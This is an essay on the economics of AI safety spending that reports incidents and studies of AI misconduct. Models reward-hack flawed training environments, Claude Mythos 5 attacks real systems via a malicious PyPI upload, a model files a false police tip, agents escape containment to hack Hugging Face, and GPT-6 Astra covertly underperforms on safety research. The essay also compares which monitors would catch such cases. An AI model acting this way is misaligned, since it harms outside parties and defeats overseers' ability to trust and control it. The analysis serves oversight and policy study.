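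More money can make up for only some of the lost time. Ten testers have as many working hours in one week as one tester has in ten weeks, but in that week they can't follow up a finding that takes a month to understand. OpenAI could also have used the same testers on the same budget and waited for their results before giving the model to its staff, though that would have delayed its own research.

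### Checks that fell behind

The clearest case of a shortage comes from Anthropic's training. Models learn partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks that reward success. If a task is flawed, a model may earn the reward by cheating and learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems arose faster than Anthropic could fix them.

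In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could win by cheating. It returned them to use only after fixing them.

More reviewers would probably have helped, but Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and new staff using the same criteria might have made the same mistake. The company could also have avoided the backlog by producing environments more slowly, which is roughly what the freeze achieved.

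Anthropic then tested what happens without such checks by training a model on 80 environments it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment concentrated the flawed tasks, so it can't show how much harm a few missed ones do in normal training, but it suggests that finding them is worth the money.

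The same spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If they spent ten weeks on this, their time cost about $12 million at $200 an hour. Anthropic evidently had the people and the money, but its leaders had to decide to redirect them. The company admits, however, that the effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

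### A test with an open internet connection

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. The partner had built hacking exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems instead of the fictional target.

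In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic found that the model had kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. The earliest incident dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

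Checking the connection before each exercise could have prevented all four. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single defence, the set-up of the environment. It now asks partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, to state in the instructions what the model may access, and to watch the model while it works.

Anthropic also tested whether various monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

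| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Reliably caught this kind of behaviour |
| Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The last result shows that a company can pay for a monitor and still miss its worst case. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic also knew what had happened when it ran these tests, so the successful monitors might do less well against a new kind of case.

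Live monitoring was affordable. At the earlier estimate of $1.50 per run, it would have cost about $210,000 to monitor the roughly 141,000 runs whose transcripts Anthropic searched first. The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the real cost per run could be far higher. Even at 100 times the estimate, the total of $21 million would be about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic had chosen how much to monitor, and it had underestimated the danger. It had switched off its models' hacking safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

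More testing before release would have helped only if someone had thought of the right test. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Five runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem, since the chance of seeing no such action in all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time, so five runs would miss the problem in about one case out of six. Running the exercise a few times would have cost very little compared with the search through old transcripts that followed.

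### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police said there was a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called unacceptable.

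More monitoring could have shortened the delay, though the dates don't show how much of that time Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much deciding what to do. But a review after the event couldn't have stopped the submission. Anthropic had chosen to let a model act on live websites that nobody had picked for the purpose. Blocking the model from submitting forms, or giving it copies of websites, would have removed the risk with a modest amount of engineering work. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which costs little money but makes some tests less realistic.

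The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and much less serious than that of the hacking incidents.

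In most of these cases, Claude couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Better access controls would block particular workarounds, but the habit comes from training. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce the habit, and nobody can predict how much research that will take. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in its October share filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "may be outdated". Companies list almost every conceivable problem in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of underfunding.

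### Whether money buys results

Some safety problems seem to get better with more spending. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

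When researchers can measure a failure reliably, a company can pay for more agents to try more methods and keep whatever improves the score. But someone had already identified and defined these ten failures, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a frontier one. An agent could also improve the score without fixing the underlying problem.

AI is much less useful for choosing what to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have been barely better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer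 models scored near chance and one scored below it.

A company choosing between two proposals would agree with the experts 50% of the time by tossing a coin, 60% by asking the best of the original models, and 77% by asking people. The experts' labels could also be wrong, since people often disagree about which research will prove useful. Still, a company that used AI both to generate proposals and to choose among them could spend a lot on the weaker ones.

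Money spent on safety research can also be wasted if the AI model doing the work underperforms. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

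The model didn't tell users that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI conceded that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The result covers one model and one set of tasks, so other safety work may not be affected in the same way.

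The finding is a serious problem for anyone who measures safety by compute or money. At 10% instead of 16%, a developer gets about five-eighths of the output for the same compute, and would need 60% more compute to make up the difference. If agents like this did all of a company's safety research, spending 6% of R&D compute on safety would achieve only what 3.75% should. The company's records would still show 6%, and the people compiling them might not know anything was wrong.

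A company would reveal more by reporting outcomes, such as how many planted breaches its monitors catch, how long it takes to discover an incident, and how often a fault returns after a fix. For example, Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, which is more informative about its monitoring of evaluations than any budget figure. Companies could manipulate these measures too, for example by planting breaches that are easy to catch. A count of known incidents would be the least reliable measure, because a company that looks harder finds more of them.

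### Whether there are enough qualified people

A company with plenty of money may still be unable to hire people who can do the work. If AI agents produced 1,000 research proposals a week and an expert needed two hours to assess each, the company would need 50 experts working full-time to assess them all. Anthropic's backlog in the spring had a similar cause, since its monitors could flag environments faster than people could judge them.

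Outside evaluators have the same problem. METR agreed to investigate the hacking incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. That same autumn, it published its 11-week study of Anthropic's research, and it also tests new models before release. Several developers rely on METR, and it can't investigate all of them thoroughly at once unless its staff grows.

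In other fields, funding looks like the tighter limit. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its $2 million grant programme for independent research on AI and mental health had received more than 1,000 applications. If each grant were $100,000, the programme could fund 20. Even if only one in ten proposals were good, at least 80 good ones would go unfunded.

The shortage therefore depends on the job. Anthropic could move product engineers into security within weeks, because much of the work was ordinary engineering, such as restricting accounts and blocking outgoing network traffic. People who can judge unfamiliar safety research, or work out why a model attacked a real company, take much longer to train. A developer that offers them higher salaries may fix its own shortage by hiring them away from an evaluator or a competitor. Paying to train new people would increase the total number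 available, but not in time for a model due for release next month.

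## Why might a company spend too little, or too much?

A company that cares only about profit still has a reason to enforce its rules, because breaches cost it money. It also has a reason to limit that spending, because each extra dollar usually prevents less harm than the one before. Critics worry that companies spend too little when other people bear most of the harm, and even less when rivals are racing to release better models.

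### The company's own calculation

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, worked out where a company should stop in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They wrote about computer security, but the calculation fits any protection that makes a costly breach less likely. It has three inputs:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing extra.
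- *L*, the loss, is what a breach would cost the company.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach that remains after the company spends *z*.

Gordon and Loeb also allow for the chance that nobody attacks, which matters little for a chatbot that people try to misuse every day. They assume that spending always lowers the risk, but that each dollar lowers it by less than the last. The company's net benefit is:

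[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The company gains by spending more as long as another dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar. It should stop when the last dollar cuts that loss by exactly one dollar, which is when −(∂*S*/∂*z*) × *L* = 1.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of a misuse scandal that would cost it $2 billion in fines, legal bills and lost customers. Its expected loss is then $200 million a year. Suppose also that every $20 million it spends on protection halves the remaining risk.

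| Annual spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $200 million | $200 million |
| $20 million | 5% | $100 million | $120 million |
| $40 million | 2.5% | $50 million | $90 million |
| $60 million | 1.25% | $25 million | $85 million |
| $80 million | 0.625% | $12.5 million | $92.5 million |

The third $20 million is worth spending because it saves $25 million, but the fourth is not, because it saves only $12.5 million. If the developer can choose any amount, the best is about $56 million, or 28% of the expected loss.

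When each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, as here, *S* = *ve*⁻ᵏᶻ, where *k* measures how well the protection works. The best amount to spend is then ln(*kvL*)/*k*, which as a share of the expected loss is ln(*kvL*)/(*kvL*). That share peaks at 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *kvL* equals *e* (about 2.72). If *kvL* is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb found the same 37% maximum for a second broad family of functions.

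The ceiling applies to the expected loss, so it doesn't determine what share of revenue or compute a company should spend. It also depends on how spending reduces risk. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that met Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and justified spending up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the figure could approach 100%. This might happen with a protection that does little until it is nearly complete, such as security against state hackers. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, the kind that safety frameworks address.

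### When other people bear the loss

Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked another company, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the economic damage minimal but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet.

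Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Suppose the scandal in the example would also cost other people $18 billion, none of which the developer would pay. The developer would still spend $56 million on protection, leaving a 1.4% yearly risk of a scandal and an expected loss to outsiders of about $260 million. Spending another $66 million would cut the outsiders' expected loss to $26 million, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $26 million, so the developer would be $40 million worse off.

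Lawsuits and fines can narrow this gap by making the company pay for some of the outside harm. The table shows the best amount for the company to spend, depending on how much of that $18 billion it has to pay. The last row, where it pays all of it, also shows the best amount for society as a whole. The second column assumes, as before, that halving the risk costs $20 million, while the third assumes it costs $500 million.

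| Share of outside harm the developer expects to pay | Best spending, cheap protection | Best spending, expensive protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $56 million | $0 |
| 20% | $86 million | $0 |
| 50% | $105 million | $304 million |
| 100% | $122 million | $736 million |

When protection is cheap, even a modest chance of paying damages closes almost half the gap, but when it is expensive, the developer spends nothing until it expects to pay about 29% of the harm to outsiders. Companies are therefore most likely to underinvest in expensive protections against harm to outsiders, even if they maintain cheap ones well.

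Victims often can't recover their losses. Someone hurt by a scam may never learn which model wrote the message, and a court may blame the scammer rather than the developer. Some fines are also small, such as those under California's SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.003% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $30 billion a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $900 million for the same developer.

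A company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns. If a developer is worth $500 billion and causes $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most a tenth of the total. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

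### What competition adds

A company in a race may also fall behind if it waits for safety test results, since a rival can launch first.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

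If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The result depends on the assumption that the winning team takes the whole prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, and that knowing more about one another's capabilities also increases it.

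*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rival companies that divide their spending on compute between safety and performance. Safety determines the probability of a disaster, while performance matters only relative to the other companies, so a company that improves its model forces the others to spend more just to keep their positions. The researchers used a computer to find the spending levels at which no company would want to change its choice, then studied what happens when a subsidy makes compute cheaper for some of them. Subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often reduces the risk, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often increase it, possibly because the extra compute brings the companies closer together and makes them compete harder.

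*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which raises a company's chance of being first to build AGI. Its main assumption is that a catastrophe hurts every company, including any that stayed out of the race. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

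An invented example shows how joining a race can be rational. If a company stays out while its rivals race, it faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100 points, so its expected loss is 20 points. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, but if there is no catastrophe, it has a one in four chance of winning a prize worth 40 points. Its expected loss is then 14.2 points. Each company therefore expects to lose less by joining, even though all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

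The effect of money also depends on the number of companies. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it also makes the outcome safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

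Companies can sometimes slow AI development without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while the level of capability that the world can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. If the companies are tied slightly above this level, both may pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race. Both companies may always race even if the safe level rises nearly as fast as they can develop AI.

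In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan notes that such pauses are harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information increases the danger, but the results probably differ because of timing. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information about rivals only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. When companies can keep reacting to one another, they can also use information to check that their rivals have slowed down. Companies release models every few weeks, which is closer to the second case, so the argument for publishing measures of progress still holds.

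Gan also divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for profits, harm to outsiders and competition with rivals. Each needs a different remedy. Liability can make a company take harm to outsiders into account, but a company that pays for all the harm it causes might still rush to beat a rival.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals influence safety decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They chose it less often when they personally faced the highest risk, but this difference wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance in the statistical analysis. A simple game can't show how a company's board would behave, though the players' response to unsafe opponents fits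 the idea that one company's carelessness spreads to others.

The present market doesn't fit the assumption that the winner takes everything well. A company can evidently fall behind for a few months and still grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, even though Mowshowitz thought its models had gone through a rough patch compared with OpenAI's. But the leading companies may be competing for more than current revenue. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is for AI to help build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

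### Commercial reasons to invest in safety

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, although race models treat safety as a cost. A bank wants an agent that stays within its permissions, and a hospital wants a model that flags uncertain answers. A developer that trains its models to behave in these ways can sell more of them and reduce harm.

Safety practices can also attract staff. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies put pressure on careless ones. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He is promoting his own company and gives no figures, but his account is plausible because skilled researchers in the field can choose their employer. This pressure works only for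 practices that candidates notice and care about.

Research meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable, which gives a company another reason to pay for it. But this weakens the case that the spending reduces risk, because the research may bring more dangerous models sooner. In his paper on compute, Gan finds that a regulator can set a constant share for safety research before anyone knows how well that research works, and lose little by doing so, unless the research also advances capabilities.

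These incentives are strongest where the victim is a customer and weakest where the victims are strangers.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Company's own reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Strong: the customer can leave |
| A model reproduces song lyrics | The copyright owner | Strong: publishers can sue |
| A chatbot worsens a user's crisis | The user and their family | Moderate: lawsuits and bad publicity |
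| A scammer writes messages with a model | Strangers | Weak: victims rarely trace the model |
| A model helps with a biological weapon | The public | Limited: the damage could exceed the company's value |

Reputation strengthens the incentive in the last two rows, since a known link to an attack could ruin a developer. An attack can also damage the reputations of companies that had no part in it. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. Carelessness at one company therefore harms its competitors as well as the public, and a company can't fully protect its own reputation by being careful.

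### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. In principle, it should therefore consider harm to outsiders even when it can't be sued for that harm. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the people harmed have to rely on directors' judgement or other laws.

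Anthropic also describes safety as a business risk. It has already lost a customer over its usage rules. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the dispute could also lead other customers to delay or skip purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

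*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists further risks that Anthropic attributes to its public positions on safety, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. A competitor that kept quiet about safety might avoid these risks. Anthropic says it expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

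In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers harm mainly where it could cost Anthropic money. He wants the company to publish a second document on harms to everyone else, such as workers losing skills by relying on AI. He makes his case using a register of AI harms that he helped create, but his point about the filing follows from its purpose. Securities law requires a company to warn investors, so a warning about harm to other people belongs in the filing only if that harm could affect the share price.

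A cautious legal department could also oppose the kind of testing that liability is supposed to encourage, because a company that investigates a danger and publishes what it finds creates evidence that it knew about the danger. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic tells investors that opponents could use its public statements about AI risks against it in court.

### How a company can spend too much

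Protection can cost users more than it saves. At the rates given earlier, if users sent 1 billion harmless queries a day, Anthropic's first classifiers would waste about 55,000 more hours of their time each day than the later version. If an hour is worth $20, that is about $400 million a year. The stricter first version would be worth using, for society as a whole, only if it prevented at least that much additional harm. It probably wouldn't for rude jokes, but it might for biological weapons, where a single success could be disastrous.

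A company may still choose the stricter filter because refusing a legitimate question draws less attention than giving a dangerous answer. A dangerous answer can lead to headlines and lawsuits, while a chemist who can't get help with a legitimate question usually gives up. Companies may therefore spend too much on preventing embarrassing answers and too little on less visible dangers. A larger safety budget wouldn't necessarily correct this.

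Excessive caution can also send people to less careful suppliers. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that developers face pressure to stop customers moving to models with downloadable weights, which can be cheaper and which some people consider safer. The original developer cannot monitor a user who removes the safeguards from such a model.

Delay also harms people outside the company. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and says his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, patients would gain far more from faster progress than the developer would earn from it. A company that considers only its own profits would then undervalue speed as well as safety. Which error is larger depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be determined from one company's budget.

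Companies can also waste money by each paying for the same work. If five developers separately ran the $1.9 million laboratory trial described earlier, they would spend $9.5 million to learn what they could all have learned from one trial. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even where cooperation clearly helps.

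### Why rivals ask for common rules

Company leaders have described their own incentives much as the race models do. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI by July 2026, though they disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

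In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He argued that if developers coordinated their pace, they would have time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't exploit it. AI stocks fell that week, which showed the companies that investors disliked the prospect of a slowdown.

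Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer an explanation that works even if the leaders are selfish. A rule that binds everyone lets each company spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals. In their model, a company could also benefit from convincingly promising to slow down, because its rivals should then slow down too. Such a promise would have to be hard to break, unlike Anthropic's voluntary pause.

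Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's support for compliance rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the rules Amodei wants would shut out small competitors, since Anthropic can afford the staff to follow complex rules and a ten-person start-up can't. The European cost estimates support part of this argument, because a small provider could pay 4% of its revenue for work that costs a large one 0.01%.

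Both motives could be present, and a rule's design affects which one it serves. Limits on how fast the most capable models improve would mainly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals, while lengthy paperwork for every developer would mainly burden small ones. Lawmakers could keep most of the safety benefit by applying the costly duties only to developers above a high compute or revenue threshold, as California does with the strictest parts of SB 53.

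## How much would be enough?

Proposed minimums for safety range from a quarter of a developer's compute to a third of its AI research budget. Economists who study the risk of human extinction arrive at several percent of a country's income. These are shares of very different totals. Aviation regulators instead limit how often a dangerous failure may occur and leave manufacturers to spend whatever that takes.

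### Three proposed minimums

In 2024 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should receive a third or more of AI R&D budgets, as Gan notes in his paper on compute. An R&D budget includes researchers' pay and compute but not the cost of serving customers. "Ethical use" could include work on fairness or privacy, which companies may not count as safety. The proposed third reflects a priority rather than an estimate of what the money would achieve.

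The 25% of compute that ptd proposed on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 would apply once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd took the percentage from nuclear power and chose the 205-point threshold by comparing the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $700 billion, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion and is arguably the most damaging AI attack so far.

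ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. A rise from 169 to 205 would then be 7.2 doublings, or a factor of about 147, and an attack on the scale of the Binance hack would become one costing $440 billion to $880 billion. ptd admits that the assumption is inaccurate, and the result depends heavily on it. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the damage would be $36 billion to $73 billion.

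The trigger may also come too late. ptd cites an estimate that AI would outperform top human experts at almost everything at 210 points. METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and each doubling used to correspond to five points. If it still did, companies would have less than four months to use the extra safety compute before reaching 210. ptd considers 25% far too low for such capable models, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

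The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also proposes 25% of compute for safety, but adds a 70% minimum for serving outside customers. That leaves 5% for capability research. The main aim is to slow AI development while companies keep earning revenue.

Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group concedes that researchers might keep their best code out of the experiments to stop it leaking, making the results less relevant to frontier models. It would therefore set the minimum at about 5% at first, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules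 worked.

| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Share of | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | AI R&D budget | The size of the stakes |
| ptd | 25% | Compute, from 205 points | Nuclear construction costs |
| AI Futures Project | 5%, rising to 25% | Compute | More time before dangerous capabilities |

The first two minimums are closer than they look. If R&D takes 73% of a company's compute, as in the upper estimate for Anthropic, a third of R&D compute is 24% of all compute. Anthropic's safety compute is an estimated 4.4% of its total, or about $0.43 billion a quarter. It would have to grow more than fivefold, to $2.4 billion a quarter, to reach either minimum.

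A minimum share of compute for safety doesn't determine how a company uses the rest. Under ptd's proposal, the same company could use 48% of its compute for capability research, almost twice as much as for safety. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, safety would get five times as much compute as capability research. A cap on capability research, which Dean and Larsen favour, slows development more directly but doesn't guarantee that any of the compute it frees goes to safety.

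Minimum shares grow with the company, apply equally to competitors and can protect research that won't produce results before the next release. But they reward spending regardless of what it achieves, and give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. A company that increased its safety compute fivefold in a year would also need people to decide how to use it, and people who can judge unfamiliar safety research are already scarce.

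### Comparisons with nuclear power, aviation and medicine

According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of the cost of building a nuclear plant. The 25% figure is the midpoint of that range.

The cost of nuclear safety also depends on what is counted. *Economics of nuclear power*, an online guide, reports that safety and operational changes to early US reactors raised their capital costs by about 28% on average. The changes therefore made up about 22% of the final cost. Utilities initiated 38% of this work, so regulation accounts for only about 14% of the final cost.

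*Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017), from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, implies a much lower figure. It estimates ongoing regulatory costs of $7.4 million to $15.5 million per plant each year. That would be 2% to 5% of revenue for a one-gigawatt plant that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, earning about $315 million a year. The estimate mostly covers paperwork and probably omits much of the equipment and staff that keep a reactor safe. Still, someone who wanted a low minimum for AI could cite this figure as easily as ptd cites 25%.

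The capital cost share is a poor guide to compute. A utility builds a plant once and runs it for decades, while a developer pays for compute continually and replaces its models within months. Most of a plant's safety budget goes to physical protection, such as a containment building, against accidents that engineers understand. The closest equivalents at an AI company are filters, monitors and security, but the proposed minimums would mostly pay for research that might find nothing useful.

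The nuclear percentage is also a result of safety requirements. Regulators specified what a plant had to withstand, and builders then found out what that cost. A 25% minimum for AI would waste chips if equivalent protection takes 2% of compute, and would be far too low if it takes 60%. The nuclear industry's spending also doesn't show that it spent the right amount. The American Action Forum argues that regulation discourages new reactors that would produce carbon-free electricity.

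The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of what it calls a catastrophic failure condition, as the AI Futures Project notes. Medicines regulators likewise judge a drug mainly on trial results, not on what share of its budget the manufacturer spent on safety. But engineers can test aircraft parts until they fail and learn from millions of flights, and doctors can count side effects in thousands of patients. AI developers have no comparable record for the catastrophes that most worry them, so they can't simply copy aviation's target.

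### What a society should pay: Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US annual income per person (about $85,000). Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

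In Jones's model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk of extinction. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life if humanity survives, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it could buy. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives:

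*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × value of remaining life

*η* is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious inputs are 0.01 for *η*, a 1% risk of extinction, and a value of remaining life equal to 180 years of consumption. Their product is 1.8%, so a society would spend just under 1.8% of its income.

To get fuller results, Jones has to assume how the risk falls as spending rises:

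*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*⁻ᵃˣ

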